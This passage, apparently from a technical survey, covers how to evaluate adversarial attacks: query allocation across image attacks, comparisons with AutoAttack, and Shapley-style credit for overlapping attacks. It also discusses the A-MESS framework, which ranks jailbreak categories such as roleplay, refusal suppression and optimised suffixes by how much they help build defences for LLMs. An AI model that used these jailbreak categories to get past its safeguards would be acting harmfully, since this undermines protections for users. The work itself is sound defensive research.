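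Suppose X is already in the set from the earlier example, Y needs 100 queries, and Z needs 1,000. Y gains 5 points, or 0.05 per query, while Z gains 20 points, or 0.02 per query. The method adds Y first, although Z gains four times as many points. If the budget had only 1,000 queries left, adding Y would leave 900, too few to run Z at full length.

The method needs few attack runs once the preparation is complete. To prepare, Scionis and colleagues ran every attack on every training model and recorded the best perturbation after every 10 queries. This takes a lot of computation, which Q does not include.

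The table shows where the queries went in the smallest and largest sets. Each figure includes restarts and runs aimed at particular labels.

| Norm | Attack | Set of 4,000 | Set of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero | 3,200 | 8,500 |
| ℓ0 | PDPGD | 600 | 3,200 |
| ℓ0 | FMN | 200 | 300 |
| ℓ1 | Adapted APGD | 2,900 | 9,000 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD | 800 | 2,700 |
| ℓ1 | FMN | 300 | 300 |
| ℓ2 | PDGD | 1,400 | 6,100 |
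| ℓ2 | Adapted APGD | 1,600 | 2,900 |
| ℓ2 | ALMA | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| ℓ∞ | Adapted APGD | 3,200 | 7,500 |
| ℓ∞ | FMN | 800 | 1,000 |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD | 0 | 3,500 |

FMN (Fast Minimum-Norm), PDGD (a relative of PDPGD) and ALMA are also minimum-norm attacks. Under ℓ1, FMN's ordinary run got only 100 queries even in the largest set, whereas a uniform split would have given it as many as APGD.

Restarts took up about three quarters of the 12,000 queries under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. After one run each of three or four attacks or variants, the method mostly repeated them instead of adding others. An equal-compute control makes the same comparison between a new attack and reruns of the old ones, and here the reruns were often the better use of queries. Variety still had some value, since every set contains at least three different attacks except those of 4,000 and 8,000 queries under ℓ∞, which contain two.

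### The test on 13 held-out defences

Scionis and colleagues built the sets on 17 defended models and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet, with 1,000 pictures each. Average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in every norm, so the allocations generalized beyond the training models.

The table compares the sets with AutoAttack on two measures: optimality over the whole curve, and robust accuracy at the standard limit for each dataset and norm, such as 8/255 for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞. AutoAttack gives a result for only one limit at a time, so its curve joins the results from ten limits per model with straight lines. The table counts the models, out of 13, on which the set did at least as well as AutoAttack. The last column gives the range, across models, of AutoAttack's queries per picture at the standard limit.

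| Norm and comparison | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | AutoAttack's queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, whole curve | 8 | 12 | 13 | – |
| ℓ1, standard limit | 2 | 7 | 10 | 219–3,682 |
| ℓ2, whole curve | 12 | 12 | 12 | – |
| ℓ2, standard limit | 13 | 13 | 13 | 372–7,006 |
| ℓ∞, whole curve | 9 | 10 | 10 | – |
| ℓ∞, standard limit | 4 | 5 | 5 | 192–6,691 |

AutoAttack has no version for ℓ0. The largest ℓ0 set scored between 98.1% and 99.8% on the held-out models.

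AutoAttack uses fewer queries on weak models because it skips images it has already broken. The sets of 8,000 and 12,000 used more queries than AutoAttack did on any held-out model at the standard limit, so their wins there may partly reflect extra compute.

The 4,000-query sets allow a fairer comparison, and the result depends on the norm. Under ℓ2, the 4,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models and used fewer queries on seven of them. The largest improvement was on an ImageNet model whose robust accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 16.8% under the small set, though AutoAttack used only 2,204 queries on that model. Under ℓ1, the small set used more queries than AutoAttack on every model and still did worse on 11 of the 13. Under ℓ∞, the norm that researchers test most often, AutoAttack did better on nine models, and it was still ahead of the 12,000-query set by an average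 of 0.2 percentage points.

A tester who wants the whole curve has a stronger reason to use the new sets, because AutoAttack must run again for every limit. But the differences in optimality are small. Under ℓ∞, average optimality on the held-out models was about 99.2% for AutoAttack and 99.6% for the largest set. The index also slightly favours the sets, because they consist of attacks that define the frontier, and AutoAttack does not contribute to it. Scionis and colleagues point out that the comparison at the standard limit favours AutoAttack, though, because they had not chosen the sets for that limit.

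### Diminishing gains

The score of a set of attacks depends only on the smallest perturbation the set contains for each picture. Another attack therefore improves the result on a picture only if it finds a smaller perturbation than the current minimum, and its gain is the difference between the two. Adding other attacks first can lower that minimum but never raise it, so an attack's gain can only shrink or stay the same as the set grows. For example, adding X first reduces Z's gain from 25 points to 20 and Y's from 70 to 5.

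Mathematicians call a score with this property submodular. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) proved that the number of broken inputs at a fixed limit is also submodular. Averaging over models preserves the property. Under such a score, two attacks together can't be worth more than the sum of their separate values, and they are complementary when their combined value is close to that sum.

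On the held-out models, average optimality rose more slowly as the query budget grew, as expected. Under ℓ1, it rose by 0.8 percentage points when the budget went from 4,000 to 8,000 queries, and by 0.3 when it went from 8,000 to 12,000. Under ℓ2, the increases were 0.5 and 0.2.

Giving a single attack more queries doesn't necessarily produce steadily smaller gains. An attack may find nothing useful for 300 queries and then improve quickly. This is a good reason for the greedy method to consider large increases as well as steps of 100.

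A new attack added to a large pool will usually have a small marginal gain, even if it would have had a large one ten years earlier. Because the gain depends on the pool, researchers can't compare gains from different papers unless the papers used the same pool.

### What the greedy method guarantees

Diminishing gains often make it possible to prove that a greedy method comes close to the best possible choice. This is harder to prove when attacks need different numbers of queries. Suppose that the budget is 1,000 queries, that one attack gains 2 points for 10 queries, and that another gains 100 points for 1,000. The greedy method picks the first attack because it gains more per query, 0.2 points against 0.1. That leaves 990 queries, which is too few for the second attack, so the final score is 2 instead of 100.

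Different numbers can make this result arbitrarily bad. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (Baliga, Xie and Byju, 2026) and *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) both note that choosing by gain per cost guarantees no fixed fraction of the best score. The usual remedy is to compare the greedy set with the best single item and keep whichever is better. Baliga and colleagues proved that this procedure always achieves at least 42.9% of the best possible score, and that no higher guarantee holds for it.

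Liu and colleagues had used a similar greedy method for AutoAE, an earlier system that builds attack sets for one fixed limit. They proved that the method's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best rate achievable in the number of steps it actually used, which may be fewer than its budget allowed. In the example, it would have used 10 steps and achieved the best rate possible in 10 steps. In practice, on 45 defences, AutoAE matched or improved on the results of earlier attack sets in all but one case.

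Scionis and colleagues call their method a heuristic and prove no bound for it. But their cap of 1,000 queries per run rules out the extreme example, because no run can use more than a quarter of the smallest budget. For the standard problem, Baliga and colleagues show that the greedy method alone achieves at least 52.8% of the best score when no item uses more than a quarter of the budget.

That bound doesn't carry over directly, because the standard problem has no rules about restarts and labels. Suppose only the run aimed at the third most likely wrong label would help. The method would first have to add runs aimed at the two more likely labels, which don't help by themselves. Since it considers only the next increase, it would never reach the useful run.

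The measured scores are better evidence of the quality of these particular sets than either bound. On the training models, the 4,000-query sets averaged about 97.5% under ℓ0 and more in the other norms. Because no set can score above 100%, even a perfect allocation would have raised the average by at most about 2.5 percentage points. This limit applies only to those models and that pool of attacks.

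### How a new attack moves the frontier

A score of 100% means that an attack matches the best result in the pool, which may still be far from the true minimum. Measuring that gap requires models small enough for an exact calculation. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, compared the best of seven attacks with the exact smallest perturbation on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attacks' perturbations were on average between 2.04% and 4.65% larger than the exact minimum. That is encouraging, but nobody can make the same check on the large models in these benchmarks.

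The gap is likely to be widest where all the attacks share a weakness. AttackBench and the sets of Scionis and colleagues use only attacks that follow the gradient, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are not reliable for defences that hide it. A frontier without Square Attack or a similar attack would make a defence such as k-winners-take-all look much too robust, and the attacks in the pool could still score close to 100%. Scionis and colleagues say that testers could add gradient-free attacks, because the method needs only the size of the perturbation on each picture.

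When a new attack lowers the frontier, every earlier score changes. AttackBench stores the old results, so it can recalculate the scores without rerunning the old attacks. Suppose a new attack, V, lowers the minimum on picture 3 from 6 to 3 and finds nothing better elsewhere. The frontier's total shortfall rises from 20 to 23. X's score falls from 75% to 65%, Y's from 70% to 61%, and Z's from 25% to 22%, although the attacks themselves have not changed.

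Scores can also rise. Suppose instead that a new attack W lowers the minimum on picture 4 from 10 to 7 and needs perturbations of 12 on the other three. The scale now ends at 7 instead of 10, so X rises from 75% to 82%, while Z drops from 25% to 9%. W itself scores 0%, even though it improved on the best known result for the hardest picture. That picture determines ε₀, so its own shortfall is always zero and it carries no weight in the score. With 1,000 pictures, leaving one out of the score matters little, but the length of the scale still depends on a single picture.

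For this reason, Scionis and colleagues fixed and published a reference pool of models for ranking defences. A paper that reports an attack score should likewise name the pool, its date and the query budget. It should also give the size of the perturbation on each image, so that others can recalculate the score when the best known results change. The method doesn't yet extend to jailbreaks because there is no agreed measure of how far a prompt has moved from the original request.

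## Dividing credit among attacks that overlap

An attack's marginal gain depends on which attacks are already in the set. In the ten-input example, A adds six inputs if it joins before B and none if it joins after. Both figures are correct, so a tester who wants one number for A's contribution has to decide how to weight them. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members, weights every order of joining equally.

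### The average over all orders

Let n be the number of attacks in the pool and U(S), as before, the number of inputs that the set S breaks. The Shapley value of attack i is

φ(i) = (1/n!) × Σ [U(P with i) − U(P)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and P is the set of attacks that come before i in each order. Three attacks can join in six orders. The table shows how many inputs each attack adds.

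| Order of joining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Average | 3 | 4 | 3 |

A tester can compute these figures from the outcome table without going through every order, of which there are more than two billion billion for 20 attacks. In any order, the point for an input goes to the first attack that breaks it. If k attacks break the input, each comes first among them in 1/k of the orders, so each receives 1/k of a point on average. A and B split the points for inputs 1 to 6, so each gets 3 points from these inputs. B also gets the whole point for input 7, and C gets the points for inputs 8, 9 and 10.

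Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, applied the Shapley value to SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. Solvers raise the same problem as attacks, since each succeeds on some formulas and fails on others. The Shapley value is the only rule with four properties they consider desirable: the credits add up to the value of the whole set, an algorithm that never adds anything gets zero, interchangeable algorithms get equal credit, and if the tester adds two scores together, each algorithm's credits for those scores add too. They also showed that exact calculation is fast whenever a set's score on each instance is that of its best member. The number of broken inputs is a score of this kind, and so is an optimality score based on the smallest perturbation, as long as ε₀ stays fixed.

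The success rate and the leave-one-out loss are the two extremes of this average. The success rate measures what an attack adds when it joins first, and the leave-one-out loss measures what it adds when it joins last. A adds 6 inputs when it joins first and 0 when it joins last.

The average can rank algorithms differently from either extreme. The 2014 SAT competition had a track with 33 solvers and 300 hand-designed formulas. SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value, although every formula it solved was also solved by at least one other solver. glueSplit_clasp came second, although it solved two more formulas in total than SparrowToRiss and was the only solver to solve two of the formulas. SparrowToRiss ranked higher because it solved many formulas that few others could, so it shared the credit for those formulas with fewer solvers.

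A low Shapley value can also accompany a large marginal gain. *A case study of algorithm selection for the traveling thief problem* (2016) compared solvers for a puzzle that combines route planning with packing. The solver with the lowest Shapley value was also the weakest on its own, but it improved the combined result of all the others more than any other solver did. Researchers who claim that a new attack adds something to today's pool should therefore report its marginal gain. The Shapley value is more useful for judging how much an attack matters when it's unclear which other attacks a tester will run.

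### Copies can gain credit together

Suppose someone adds an exact copy of A to the pool under another name. The pool still breaks the same inputs, but three attacks now share inputs 1 to 6, so each gets 2 points for them. The two copies of A receive 4 points together, up from 3 for A alone. B falls from 4 points to 3, although B still breaks the same inputs.

The copy helps because it gives A a second chance to join before B. With one version of A in the pool, A comes before B in half of the orders. With two, at least one comes before B in two thirds of the orders, so together they get two thirds of the six points, which is 4. With five versions, the share rises to five sixths and their joint credit to 5.

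Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this problem is general. When a score has diminishing gains, an original and one copy together receive at least as much Shapley value as the original would alone, and sometimes more. They studied markets for training data, where a seller could earn more by offering the same data under two names.

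Han and colleagues also studied the Banzhaf value, which averages an attack's marginal gain over all sets of the other attacks, weighted equally. They proved that after adding one copy of an attack, the Banzhaf values of the attack and its copy add up to the attack's original value. The table applies both rules to the ten-input example.

| Rule | Versions of A | Joint credit of A | B | C | Total |
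|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Shapley | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Shapley | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| Banzhaf | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Banzhaf | 5 | 0.94 | 1.19 | 3 | 5.13 |

The Banzhaf value removes the reward for copying, but the credits no longer add up to the ten broken inputs. B also loses more credit from the first copy than it does under the Shapley value. The leave-one-out loss gives exact copies no credit, even if they are the only attacks that break certain inputs.

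Jailbreaks often come in families of near-copies, which are harder to spot than exact copies. PAIR's three templates, for example, could enter a pool as one attack or as three, and three entries would tend to receive more combined credit than one. A tester can avoid this by merging variants before dividing the credit, but first has to decide what counts as a single attack, because the formula doesn't define it.

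### Credit for being first

*Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) proposed a version of the Shapley value that accounts for publication dates. It averages each algorithm's added contribution only over orders in which older algorithms join before newer ones. If A appeared first, B a year later and C a year after that, A would get 6 points, B would get 1 and C would get 3. A copy of A published later would get nothing. Algorithms from the same year still share credit in the usual way, so copying A would still bring extra credit if A, its copy and B all appeared in one year.

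This temporal version measures who advanced the field, which may differ from what works best now. Kotthoff and colleagues applied it to versions of quicksort, a standard method for sorting lists. The newest version, from 2009, performed best, but a version from 1961 received the most temporal credit. They accept that the ordinary Shapley value is reasonable for judging overall usefulness. If B had appeared before A, for instance, A would get no temporal credit, even though it would still break six inputs for a tester who didn't have B.

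### What an attack is worth to a defender

All the credits so far reward attacks for breaking inputs. A-MESS (Minimal Effective Attack-Subset Selection), a 2026 framework for jailbreaks, instead rewards them for improving a defence. The tester builds a defence using examples from a set S of attacks, then measures how well the defended model does on separate test data. The result is the set's utility, v(S). AttackSHAP is an attack's Shapley value with v in place of U.

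Adding an attack can never reduce the number of broken inputs, which U counts, but it can worsen the defence that v measures. The tester also can't read v(S) off an outcome table, because each set requires building and testing a new defence.

The A-MESS team used ten categories of jailbreak in three settings, each pairing one model with one defence. An in-context defence puts examples built from the attacks into the model's prompt, while adversarial training uses such examples to change the model itself.

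| Model | Defence | What the team tested |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | In-context | Whether success rate predicts utility |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Adversarial training | Whether a few measured sets can predict the rest |
| Ministral-3-8B | In-context | Which sets of two and four attacks work best |

In the first two settings, utility depends on how far the defence reduces the success rate of jailbreaks. In the third, the team also penalised defences that made the model refuse harmless requests:

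U = 0.8 × (relative fall in jailbreak success) + 0.2 × (1 − share of harmless requests refused).

Here the team uses U for utility, not the count of broken inputs. The undefended Ministral model scores 0.196, which means it refused 2% of the harmless requests. Without the second term, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

### Success rate and usefulness

On Llama-3-8B, the team ranked the ten categories once by their success rate against the undefended model and once by the utility of a defence built from each category alone. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.215 and the Kendall correlation was 0.190. Both measures equal 1 for identical rankings and are close to 0 for unrelated ones. Ignoring ties, a Kendall correlation of 0.190 means the two rankings agree on the order of about 60% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

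The team singled out three categories:

| Attack | Success rate | Rank by success | Utility | Rank by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Roleplay | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Roleplay rose seven places and the optimised suffix fell six. The roleplay result is the most striking because roleplay never succeeded as an attack, and so added nothing to the outcome table, yet examples of it produced the second-best defence.

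The ranks exaggerate the differences, though. The first and seventh categories differ in utility by only 0.058, so a little noise could reorder most of the list. Ten categories are also too few to estimate a correlation well. If we treat them as a random sample of jailbreaks, an approximate 95% interval for the Spearman correlation runs from −0.5 to 0.7. The result is therefore compatible with a fairly strong relationship between success and usefulness, although it does show that the most successful attack need not be the most useful.

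The success ranking also depends on the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting cumulative failures over repeated attempts, and roleplay might have ranked higher on that measure.

An earlier experiment found a similar mismatch in text classifiers. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) mainly studied a task in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it or does neither. People had written statements to fool models in several rounds, each against a stronger model. Sinha and colleagues trained a classifier on the first round, then added machine-made attacks based on that round and tested the classifier on the next two.

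They compared several ways of making the extra attacks. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones. Direct imitation trains a language model to write statements like the human ones. ICE adds a step that steers each statement towards its intended label. The table gives each method's success rate against the classifier trained on round 1, and that classifier's accuracy after further training on the method's examples.

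| Added attacks | Success rate | Correctly labelled | Accuracy on round 2 | Accuracy on round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler | 98% | 51% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Direct imitation | 87% | 39% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| ICE | 88% | 78% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

TextFooler had the highest success rate, but it lowered accuracy on round 2 and barely changed it on round 3. Its examples were also closer in distribution to round 2's human attacks than direct imitation's examples were, so neither success rate nor similarity to future attacks predicted usefulness. The share of correct labels didn't predict it either, since direct imitation had the most label errors and still helped.

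Sinha and colleagues found no significant correlation between any of these measures and later accuracy. With so few methods, that is weak evidence that no relationship exists. The gains were also much smaller on their other task, detecting hate speech. But TextFooler is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a more successful attack makes better training data. The experiment also measured the marginal gain that matters to a defender, because it tested how much each method improved a classifier already trained on the human attacks.

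### Estimating the value of sets nobody has tested

Ten attacks form 1,024 possible sets, counting the empty one, and calculating an exact AttackSHAP value requires the utility of every set. With adversarial training, that means training and testing about a thousand models. A-MESS instead measures a sample of sets and trains a surrogate, a model that predicts the utility of any set from the attacks it contains. The tester then calculates AttackSHAP from the predictions.

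For Qwen2.5-7B, the team measured 300 sets and used some to train the surrogate and the rest to test it.

| Sets used for training | Mean error | Variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.078 | 0.779 |
| 100 | 0.071 | 0.817 |
| 150 | 0.066 | 0.828 |
| 200 | 0.067 | 0.825 |

The surrogate stopped improving after about 150 sets. It predicts the broad pattern well, but an average error of 0.066 is too large to separate sets whose utilities differ by a few hundredths. The test also checks the predicted utilities, not the AttackSHAP values, which require the full table to calculate exactly.

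For that comparison, the team made up 90 tables, called synthetic landscapes, that each assign a utility to all 1,048,576 subsets of 20 imaginary attacks. A third of the landscapes give each attack a single strength, a third give it an area of coverage, and a third add random variation from set to set. All of them include diminishing gains, a small bonus for variety, and pairs of attacks that duplicate or reinforce each other. On these, the surrogate estimated AttackSHAP about as well as established methods or better, using hundreds of measured sets where the others needed thousands. The landscapes contain no real prompts or models, so they test the estimation method and not the worth of any jailbreak. They may also suit the surrogate better than real defences would.

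### Why the highest credits need not make the best set

A defender who can use only two attacks may not break the most inputs by choosing the two with the highest credit, even when every credit is exact. Suppose that C in the ten-input example broke only inputs 8 and 9. The credits would be 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, so the defender would choose A and B, which together break seven inputs. B and C together break nine. Credit misses this because A's credit stays at 3 even after B is chosen, when A no longer breaks any additional inputs.

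The same failure is well known in training data selection. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three clients supply data from three sources. In one case, each client has a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both hold the same two sources, and client 3 holds the third. Each client gets a credit of 1/3 in both cases, but in the second, clients 1 and 3 together cover all three sources, while clients 1 and 2 cover only two. A buyer can't tell from the credits alone which case applies.

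Wang and colleagues proved that, without restrictions on the utility function, a rule that uses only Shapley values can't compare two sets more reliably than a coin toss. This is a worst-case result, and real utility functions have more structure. Wang and colleagues also proved that when the pool divides into good and bad items, choosing the items with the highest Shapley values gives the best set, provided that replacing a bad item with a good one never lowers utility and that the number of items chosen equals the number of good ones. Credits may therefore help a defender discard attacks that make poor training data, but they are less reliable for choosing among useful attacks that overlap.

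Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, trace the problem to the different roles that items play. Adding up an item's credits ignores these differences, so the items with the highest totals may be duplicates. Tian and colleagues calculate each item's credit separately for each test example, then choose a set greedily, counting further credit on the same example for less and less. For attacks, the equivalent would be to keep each attack's credit for each input. This would show that A and B earn most of their points on the same six inputs, while C earns its points on other inputs.

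A-MESS offers two ways to choose a set directly. The greedy method works like the greedy query allocation for image attacks, but each step adds the attack that raises the measured utility most. The other method uses the surrogate's predictions to search for the best set. The team compared both with simple rankings on the synthetic landscapes. In the table, 0% is the average result of a random set, and 100% is the result of the best possible set of the same size.

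| How the set is chosen | 1 attack | 3 attacks | 5 attacks | 9 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility alone | 100% | 53% | 47% | 32% |
| Highest leave-one-out loss | 34% | 36% | 45% | 64% |
| Highest exact AttackSHAP | 65% | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Greedy | 100% | 85% | 83% | 83% |
| Surrogate search | 60% | 73% | 74% | 85% |

Utility alone is by definition the right guide for choosing a single attack, but it becomes less reliable as the set grows because it ignores overlap. The leave-one-out loss becomes more reliable, since it measures what an attack adds to all the others. AttackSHAP is more consistent across set sizes than either. It is still well behind the greedy method in percentage terms, but the difference in average utility is small. For sets of nine, the average utility was 0.67 for random sets, 0.82 for AttackSHAP, 0.84 for the greedy method and 0.89 for the best possible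 sets.

The results for real attacks come from the Ministral model. The table identifies the ten categories by the numbers 0 to 9.

| How the set is chosen | Two attacks | Utility | Four attacks | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average of five sets | – | 0.618 | – | 0.534 |
| Highest success rate | 1, 8 | 0.572 | 1, 2, 3, 8 | 0.861 |
| Highest utility alone | 2, 4 | 0.538 | 0, 2, 4, 5 | 0.545 |
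| Highest leave-one-out loss | 2, 8 | 0.645 | 2, 7, 8, 9 | 0.562 |
| Greedy and surrogate search | 1, 2 | 0.854 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.940 |

Attacks 2 and 4 produced the best defences individually but a poor one together. The greedy method must have started with attack 2, because its pair includes attack 2 and leaves out attack 4. It then selected attack 1, which added more to attack 2 than attack 4 did.

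Selecting attacks by success rate worked better here than the Llama result might suggest. The resulting pair was worse than the average random pair, but the set of four scored 0.861, far above the sets based on utility alone or leave-one-out loss. Replacing attack 8 with attack 6 would have produced the best set in the table. The comparison includes no set chosen by AttackSHAP, so only the synthetic landscapes provide evidence that the attacks with the highest AttackSHAP values can make a poor set.

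The winning margins may be partly luck, because the greedy method selects sets for high measured utility and the table then compares them on that same measure. This favours sets that happened to test well. The surrogate search chose the same sets, which is some reassurance, but a fairer test would evaluate the selected sets on new requests and new attacks. The random average fell from 0.618 to 0.534, which may mean that extra attacks can harm this defence, or only that five random sets are too few for a stable average.

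### How far the values carry over

An AttackSHAP value applies only to one pool, one model and one defence. Adding a copy of A changed B's credit in the ten-input example, and adding a new jailbreak to a real pool can change every credit in it. An eleventh category would also double the number of possible sets to 2,048, and the tester would have to measure some of the new sets before updating the surrogate.

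The defence may matter even more. The A-MESS team tested the link between success and usefulness only with an in-context defence on Llama-3-8B. Roleplay examples that work well in a prompt may be poor material for adversarial training, or may do little for a model that already resists roleplay for another reason. Testing this would require trying the same attacks with several defences on the same model. Some defences, such as a fixed reminder in the prompt to answer responsibly, don't use attack examples. The utility of such a defence is the same for every set of attacks, so the A-MESS team consider their method unsuitable for it. An attack could expose a serious flaw in that defence and still have no measurable value for building it.

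The number of measurements required also limits who can use the method. Greedily choosing four attacks out of ten requires measuring at most 10 + 9 + 8 + 7 = 34 sets, while the surrogate for Qwen2.5-7B needed about 150. A defender who only wants a good set can therefore use the greedy method instead of AttackSHAP. The extra measurements are worthwhile mainly for someone who needs to explain how much each attack contributed.

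## Classifying attacks by type and optimisation method

The measures so far require running an attack, either to count the inputs it breaks or to test a defence built from it. Classifying an attack takes less work, because a tester can often do it from the attack's description alone. Authors also rely on classification when they call an attack new because it belongs to a category nobody had tried. The value of that claim depends on whether the category describes the attack's type or only its optimisation method, the search it uses.

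### Why type and method are separate

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues) describes gradient-based attacks as one general procedure. The attack chooses a starting point, takes a step along the gradient, moves the result back within the permitted changes if it has left them, repeats this many times and returns its best attempt. The same procedure can produce very different kinds of input because it does not specify which changes are permitted. For images, these may be all changes up to a given norm, but the paper also studies attacks of this form on malware detectors and a spoken-word recognition model.

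Different search methods can also produce the same kind of input. APGD-T follows the gradient and Square Attack tries random patches, yet both return an image within the same ℓ∞ limit. Among jailbreaks, PAIR uses the model's replies to revise its prompt and DeepInception builds its prompt once, but both place the request in a fictional scenario.

A new optimisation method and a new attack type support different conclusions. If a new method makes the model fail on more images within the same limit, earlier estimates of robustness under that threat model were too high. If a new type of attack succeeds, the earlier estimates may still be accurate, but the model has a weakness outside their threat model. The tester then has to widen the threat model or keep a second outcome table, because all columns in a table must share a threat model.

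### Distortions beyond the usual norms

Different norms already define different types of attack. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. With values scaled from 0 to 1, changing all of them by 8/255 stays within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and has an ℓ2 size of about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 has an ℓ2 size of only 1, but its ℓ∞ size is almost 32 times the budget. Some changes that a person would hardly notice are large in every norm. For example, shifting a detailed picture sideways by one pixel can alter most of its values.

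In 2019, Daniel Kang, Yi Sun and colleagues argued in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* that a defender rarely knows in advance which type of change an attacker will use. They built attacks that add fog, snow or a striped texture to a picture, or alter it in the compressed form that JPEG files use. The attacker searches for the most damaging version of each distortion, so the fog in these tests is more damaging than natural fog of the same density.

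Fog and ℓ∞ changes have no common unit of size, which makes accuracies under the two hard to compare. Kang and colleagues solved this by training reference models against each distortion. Their score, Unforeseen Attack Robustness or UAR, uses six sizes of a distortion:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the reference accuracies at the same sizes).

Suppose that a model trained against ℓ∞ changes has accuracies of 70%, 50%, 40%, 20%, 12% and 8% under fog, and that the reference models, trained against fog, have 80%, 75%, 70%, 65%, 60% and 50%. The sums are 200 and 400, so the model's UAR is 50. A low UAR means that training could have helped but this model's training did not, whereas a low accuracy alone could mean that the fog was too thick for any model.

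Kang and colleagues found that attacks under the usual norms gave largely redundant information about a defence, and that training against one or even several types of distortion failed to make models robust to other types. In a companion study, the same group tested 32 attacks of five types and found that robustness to one type could reduce robustness to another. However, attacks under different norms are not always redundant. Scionis and colleagues point to models that resist ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes but are much weaker under ℓ0 and ℓ1.

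### Failed transfer as evidence

Such failures show that two attack types differ more reliably than their names do. If a model trained on type X resists X but still fails under type Y, then Y exploits something that the training did not remove. This inference requires the model to resist X under more than one search method, since a defence can overfit to the particular attack used in training. It also requires Y to be small enough that a model trained on Y could withstand it. UAR uses reference models to check this.

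Successful transfer is harder to interpret, because it may follow from geometry alone. On a CIFAR-10 image, an ℓ∞ change of up to 2/255 has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.43. A model that resists every ℓ2 change up to 0.5 must therefore also resist all of those ℓ∞ changes, even if the two types exploit different weaknesses at larger sizes. This is one good reason to test a wide range of sizes for each type, as the companion study recommended.

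The usual objection to testing more types is that the list has no end. After fog, a tester can add rain, dust, lens flare or a newly invented distortion that no defence has seen. Carlini and colleagues defend the norms on the grounds that a precise limit makes claims testable, and their argument applies here too. Testers could use the transfer test to limit the list, adding a distortion only if models that resist the existing ones still fail under it.

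### Building 576 attacks from interchangeable parts

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022) mostly varied the optimisation method, whereas the work on unforeseen attacks varied the attack type. They broke down eight well-known image attacks and found that each could be described as a set of choices from six short lists.

| Component | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
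| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini-Wagner, difference of logits ratio, or the score of the correct label | 4 |
| Saliency map, a rule for weighting the input values | Two published rules, or none | 3 |
| Norm that shapes each step | ℓ0, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ | 3 |
| Random starting point | On or off | 2 |
| Change of variables, which keeps pixel values in their valid range | On or off | 2 |
| Optimiser, the rule for taking steps | Four published rules | 4 |

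The lists give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 576 combinations, of which 568 were new. In this scheme, several well-known attacks differ from another attack in only one component. PGD is an older attack called BIM with a random starting point, APGD-CE is PGD with a different optimiser, and APGD-DLR is APGD-CE with a different loss.

To rank the combinations, Sheatsley and colleagues defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack. At each budget, it uses whichever attack leaves the model with the lowest accuracy, so its curve follows the lower edge of all the individual curves. An attack's score is the area between its own curve and that edge. The budget can include computing time as well as perturbation size:

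budget = perturbation size + θ × time,

with θ between 0, which ignores time, and 2. No single attack was best at every budget.

The Pareto Ensemble Attack is a weaker benchmark than the attack frontier because it uses one attack for all inputs at a given budget, while the frontier takes the best attack for each input separately. It can therefore identify strong attacks but not complementary ones. In the ten-input example, it would choose B.

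Some of the new combinations were stronger than the known attacks. On MNIST, the best combination needed 41% less perturbation than the best known attack to push a model's accuracy below 1% under ℓ0, 50% less under ℓ2 and 8% less under ℓ∞. This comparison counted DeepFool and FAB as failures because they never reached 1%, even though they reduced accuracy faster than almost any other attack. Sheatsley and colleagues preferred the area score for this reason.

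### What made attack performance vary

The main finding was that an attack's rank depends on the dataset and threat model used to test it. The team used seven datasets of images, phishing websites, network intrusions and malware, and trained an ordinary and a defended model on each. Rankings carried over fairly well between threat models with the same norm, but not between different norms. Rankings on CIFAR-10 did not resemble those on any other dataset.

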